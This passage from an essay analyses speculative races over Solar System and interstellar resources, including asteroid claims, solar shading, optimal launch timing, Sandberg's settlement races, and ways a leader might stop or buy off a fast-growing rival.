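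Asteroids are much harder to run out of. Even the improved leader that grows 10,000-fold before the follower catches up would have used only about three-millionths of the belt. But it could claim most of the belt while leaving nearly all the material untouched. The belt contains more than a million asteroids over a kilometre across, and a leader with a billion tons of equipment could send a 100-ton factory to a million of them with a tenth of its stock.

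Such claims would be weak unless the leader could defend them. A 100-ton factory can't easily stop another machine from landing on the far side of the same asteroid, and a single asteroid of that size could be enough for a follower to catch up. The leader could defend a few large bodies more easily, and Ceres alone contains about a third of the belt's mass.

### Shading collectors near the Sun

JordanStone's forum post describes a way to take energy from a rival without touching its equipment. A latecomer could build collectors closer to the Sun, where they would catch the light first. The rival could respond by building closer still, and so on until the collectors melted or became too hard to cool. The side with the best heat-resistant design might win even if it started late.

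Building close to the Sun also requires less material, because the area needed to surround the Sun is proportional to the square of the distance from it. With film as light as Binder's, catching all the sunlight would require about nine times the mass of the asteroid belt at Earth's distance, but less than a tenth of the belt's mass at a tenth of that distance. A latecomer with a small share of the Solar System's material could therefore, in principle, capture nearly all the Sun's energy.

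Heat is the main obstacle. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, a thin black sheet facing the Sun reaches about 770 °C. Aluminium melts at 660 °C, and ordinary silicon solar cells produce almost no power above about 300 °C. Tilting the sheet would cool it only by reducing the light it catches. A heat engine could replace the solar cells, but it would need a large radiator kept cooler than the collector.

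A mirror absorbs less light, so it could work closer in. It would shade a rival just as well, but its owner would gain energy only by sending the reflected light to something that could use it.

Getting there also takes a lot of energy. An electric thruster like the one in Shubov's survey would need about 5,800 MJ per kilogram to spiral in from Earth's orbit to a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, about 140 times the energy needed to make the film. Solar sails could reduce this but would add to the delay.

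The latecomer couldn't easily choose whom to shade, either. A collector at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun completes an orbit every 11.5 days, so it can't stay in front of a slower rival farther out. To take a tenth of the rival's sunlight, the latecomer would need a whole band of collectors that blocked a tenth of the light passing through it. If Earth lay behind the same band, it would lose a tenth of its sunlight too.

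JordanStone assumes the rivals compete without fighting, but people would probably treat losing their sunlight as an attack. The inner collectors would be thin, fragile and easy to find. An incumbent with more factories could also copy the better design and build the inner layer itself, so shading helps a latecomer only if it keeps its lead in materials long enough to cover the inner orbits.

### Later ships that arrive first

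A side that has lost the race for the Solar System might still reach other stars first. In that race, the speed of its ships matters more than the doubling time of its factories, and a faster ship can leave later and still arrive earlier.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when to leave. If a journey would take $\tau_0$ years today and the speed of ships doubles every $h$ years, a traveller who waits $t$ years arrives after

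$$t + \frac{\tau_0}{2^{t/h}}$$

years. The total is smallest when the remaining journey takes $h/\ln 2$ years. This is the same rule as for the astronomers who waited for a faster computer.

Centauri Dreams describes Kennedy's example of a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 km a second it would take 12,000 years. If speed doubles every century, the formula gives these arrival times:

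| Departure | Travel time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12,000 years | Year 12,000 |
| Year 300 | 1,500 years | Year 1,800 |
| Year 600 | 188 years | Year 788 |
| Year 638 | 144 years | Year 782 |
| Year 800 | 47 years | Year 847 |

A ship that leaves in year 300 arrives more than 10,000 years before one that leaves now. But after year 638, further waiting costs more time than it saves. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes nearly the same result from Kennedy, a 145-year journey that starts in about 635 years, and gives the assumed growth rate as 1.4 per cent a year. Speed would double in 50 years at that rate, so the figure probably refers to energy or the economy. (A ship's speed rises only with the square root of its energy.)

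The best departure date depends heavily on how quickly travel speeds grow. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used speed records from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe and found that top speed doubled every 15 years. If that continued, travellers facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years, and they would arrive about 55 years from now. Waiting doesn't help if the journey already takes less than about 22 years. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and speed can't double again once a ship passes half the speed of light.

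Kennedy thought it irrational to wait for a sudden breakthrough, because the general growth rate already includes the effects of inventions. That assumption is doubtful when one rival may acquire a much faster generation of replicators. If a follower's energy supply doubled every week, it could double the speed of its probes every two weeks until they neared the speed of light. Waiting to launch would then stop being useful within months or a few years, rather than centuries.

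Kennedy (2013) expects the existence of a best departure date to split societies into competing groups, since only the first to arrive can be sure of a return on their investment. One reader of Centauri Dreams raised the separate problem that ships may not improve at all if everyone waits instead of building them.

### Sandberg's settlement races

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considered groups that can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency and send out self-replicating probes. He assumed that nobody can profitably seize a claimed star system, because the owner could destroy its resources before losing them. Under this assumption, the first group to reach a system owns it.

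If two such groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins everywhere. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places as the poorer group and uses its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but the richer group could do the same. But dust and radiation limit how fast probes can travel. Once both groups reach that limit, extra energy no longer helps and the result depends partly on luck.

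If technology is still improving, a group should delay a launch by a time $d$ when

$$d < L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right),$$

where $L$ is the distance, $v_1$ the speed available now and $v_2$ the speed available after the delay. For a star 4.3 light years away, going from half to nine-tenths of the speed of light is worth a wait of up to 3.8 years. For a destination a billion light years away, an extra billionth of the speed of light is worth waiting a year.

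This could lead both groups to wait until their technology stops improving, at which point the richer one wins. Sandberg concludes that the weaker group may do better to launch early and in secret. This means that a follower in the Solar System that overtook the leader too late to win many asteroids could still build faster probes, but only if it had enough energy to launch them. For the same reason, JordanStone argues that controlling the Sun's energy matters more than an early start towards the stars.

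Sandberg also describes an interstellar version of leapfrogging. In his example, one group has 80 per cent of the Solar System's resources and sends probes to a destination 200 light years away. Its probes travel at 0.83 times the speed of light and arrive after 240 years. The poorer group's probes could reach only 0.55 times the speed of light and would take 361 years. If the poorer group first settles nearby space and uses the resources there to launch faster probes, those can arrive after 214 years.

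The poorer group would have to gather resources for at least seven years, but no more than 40. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that putting a new star system's resources to use would take about 40 years, which is all the time available. The strategy also works only if the richer group makes the mistake of leaving nearby space unclaimed. *To reduce astronomical waste* warns that while some stay behind to improve their technology, others may occupy the surrounding space and could block their probes.

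### Stopping a follower early

A leader that expects to lose a growth race could try to end it while the follower is still small.

The leader could destroy the first ton of equipment of a follower that doubles every week with a single strike, but it would have to find the equipment and reach it in time. If the leader detects the follower's heat in week 20 and sends missiles that take three months, the follower will grow from 1,000 tons to about eight million before they arrive. Lasers would be faster if the leader had powerful ones close enough.

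A partly successful strike wouldn't hold the follower back for long. If it destroyed 99.9 per cent of the follower's stock, the remainder would replace the loss in ten weeks, compared with ten years for a side that doubled yearly. A fast follower therefore has good reason to divide its stock among several hidden sites early, since the leader would have to find nearly all of them.

JordanStone suggests hiding collectors by turning their thin edges towards Earth, or by working on an asteroid on the far side of the Sun. Both methods rely on the leader watching only from Earth. A leader with factories across the Solar System could put telescopes in many places, though it would still have to search a great many asteroids.

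If the follower is still on Earth, the leader might try to stop it from leaving. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether filling low orbits with debris could do this. In its worst case, the debris consists of millimetre-sized particles that each destroy any rocket they hit. With enough debris to cause ten expected collisions per launch, the follower would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. Forethought says this would take 6,000 tons of debris, but its formula gives about 60,000 tons. The difference comes from an error in converting kilograms to tons.

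Forethought thinks the real amount would be perhaps ten to 1,000 times larger, and that shielding could defeat the attempt. Other countries would also see the launches and could sabotage them or unite against whoever was responsible. Bringing debris from the Moon would be awkward, because the debris would need to slow down to stay in a low orbit.

A small seed is especially hard to block with debris because it can travel on a smaller rocket, and the expected number of collisions is proportional to the rocket's frontal area. Forethought assumed an area of 100 square metres, which gives ten expected collisions. A rocket with a tenth of that area would face one, and more than a third of such rockets would get through. Once a 1 kg seed had reached an asteroid, the debris would not affect its growth.

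There may be better ways to stop launches. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* points out that armed forces probably already study how to stop missiles while their engines are still firing. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that, without clear rules, access to space could come to depend on military superiority. A leader with that superiority could inspect or shoot down launches, but it would have to act before knowing which one carried the seed.

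**Purchase.** The leader could also offer the follower a share of the resources in exchange for its technology. Suppose the leader has 1 per cent of the belt and an 80 per cent chance of destroying a follower that would otherwise take 97 per cent. The follower would then get about 19 per cent on average, so it might accept a guaranteed 20 per cent, and the leader would avoid the effort and risk of an attack. The follower can demand a larger share as it grows and becomes harder to stop.

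The guarantee is hard to make believable. The leader could break the agreement once it has the new machines and a much larger stock, and a follower that kept a hidden seed could break it too. If neither side can inspect the other, the leader may prefer to attack on suspicion, because a follower whose industry doubles every week could grow a thousandfold while the leader waits for proof.
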